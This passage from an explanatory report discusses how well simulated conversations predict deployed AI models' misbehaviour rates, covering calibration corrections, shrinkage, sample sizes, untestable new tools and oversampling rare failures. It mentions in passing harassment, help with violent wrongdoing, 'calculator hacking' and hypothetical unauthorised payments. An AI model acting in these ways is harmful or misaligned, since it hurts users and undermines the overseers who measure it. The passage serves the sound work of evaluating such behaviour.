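| Simulated rate × 1.38 | 1.4 times | 286 |
| GPT-5.2's real rate × simulated change | 1.4 times | 218 |

The correction brings the total much closer but improves individual forecasts only a little. The last row uses the simulation only for the relative change between the two models and takes the starting level from real use, so an error that affects both models equally cancels out. An evaluator does the same when combining Static-99R's B1 with a local base rate. With only nine categories, the differences between the methods are too small to show which is best.

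Correcting each behaviour's forecast separately would be risky with so little history. Harassment forecasts were too low by factors of 1.8, 1.9 and 1.7 in the three versions, so a correction based on the first two would have worked very well for the third. For help with violent wrongdoing, the first two forecasts were too low by factors of 1.4 and 4.0, but the third, 15.9, was exactly right, and a correction based on the first two would have raised it to 37.

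Shrinkage also applies here. Averaging the simulated rate and the old rate on a log scale would have barely changed the typical error across all 20 behaviours, but it would have cut the error on calculator hacking from a factor of 21 to a factor of 8.

Misbehaviour rates are far easier to re-measure regularly than recidivism rates, since the GPT-5.4 check needed only replies from the second and third weeks after release. The number of cases is again the limit. Estimating a rate to within about 30% takes about 50 cases, which means collecting a million replies for a behaviour that occurs 5 times in 100,000. Developers also replace models quickly. By the start of December 2026, three months after Astra's release, AISI had tested its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). A developer that waits for errors from several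 versions before correcting its forecasts may be correcting for software and users that have since changed.

None of these repairs works if a new model comes with new tools. Suppose a developer lets its chatbot make payments. Old conversations contain no requests to pay anyone, so replaying them will show no unauthorised payments, and multiplying zero by any correction still gives zero. Static-99R avoids this problem because its ten items can be scored for every man it was designed to assess. The developer would have to invent payment tasks, which brings back the difficulty of making tests realistic, or release the tool to a few users first and measure the rate among them.

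Simulations also miss very rare behaviours. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, but it will happen about 100 times if people have a billion conversations with the model.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely, then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose a failure occurs once in a million conversations overall, but only in the 1% that concern computer security. A random sample of 200,000 conversations would probably contain no cases. A sample of 200,000 security conversations would contain about 20, and multiplying the rate there by 1% would give the overall rate. But the developer has to know which topic to sample, and the estimate would omit any failures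 outside it.
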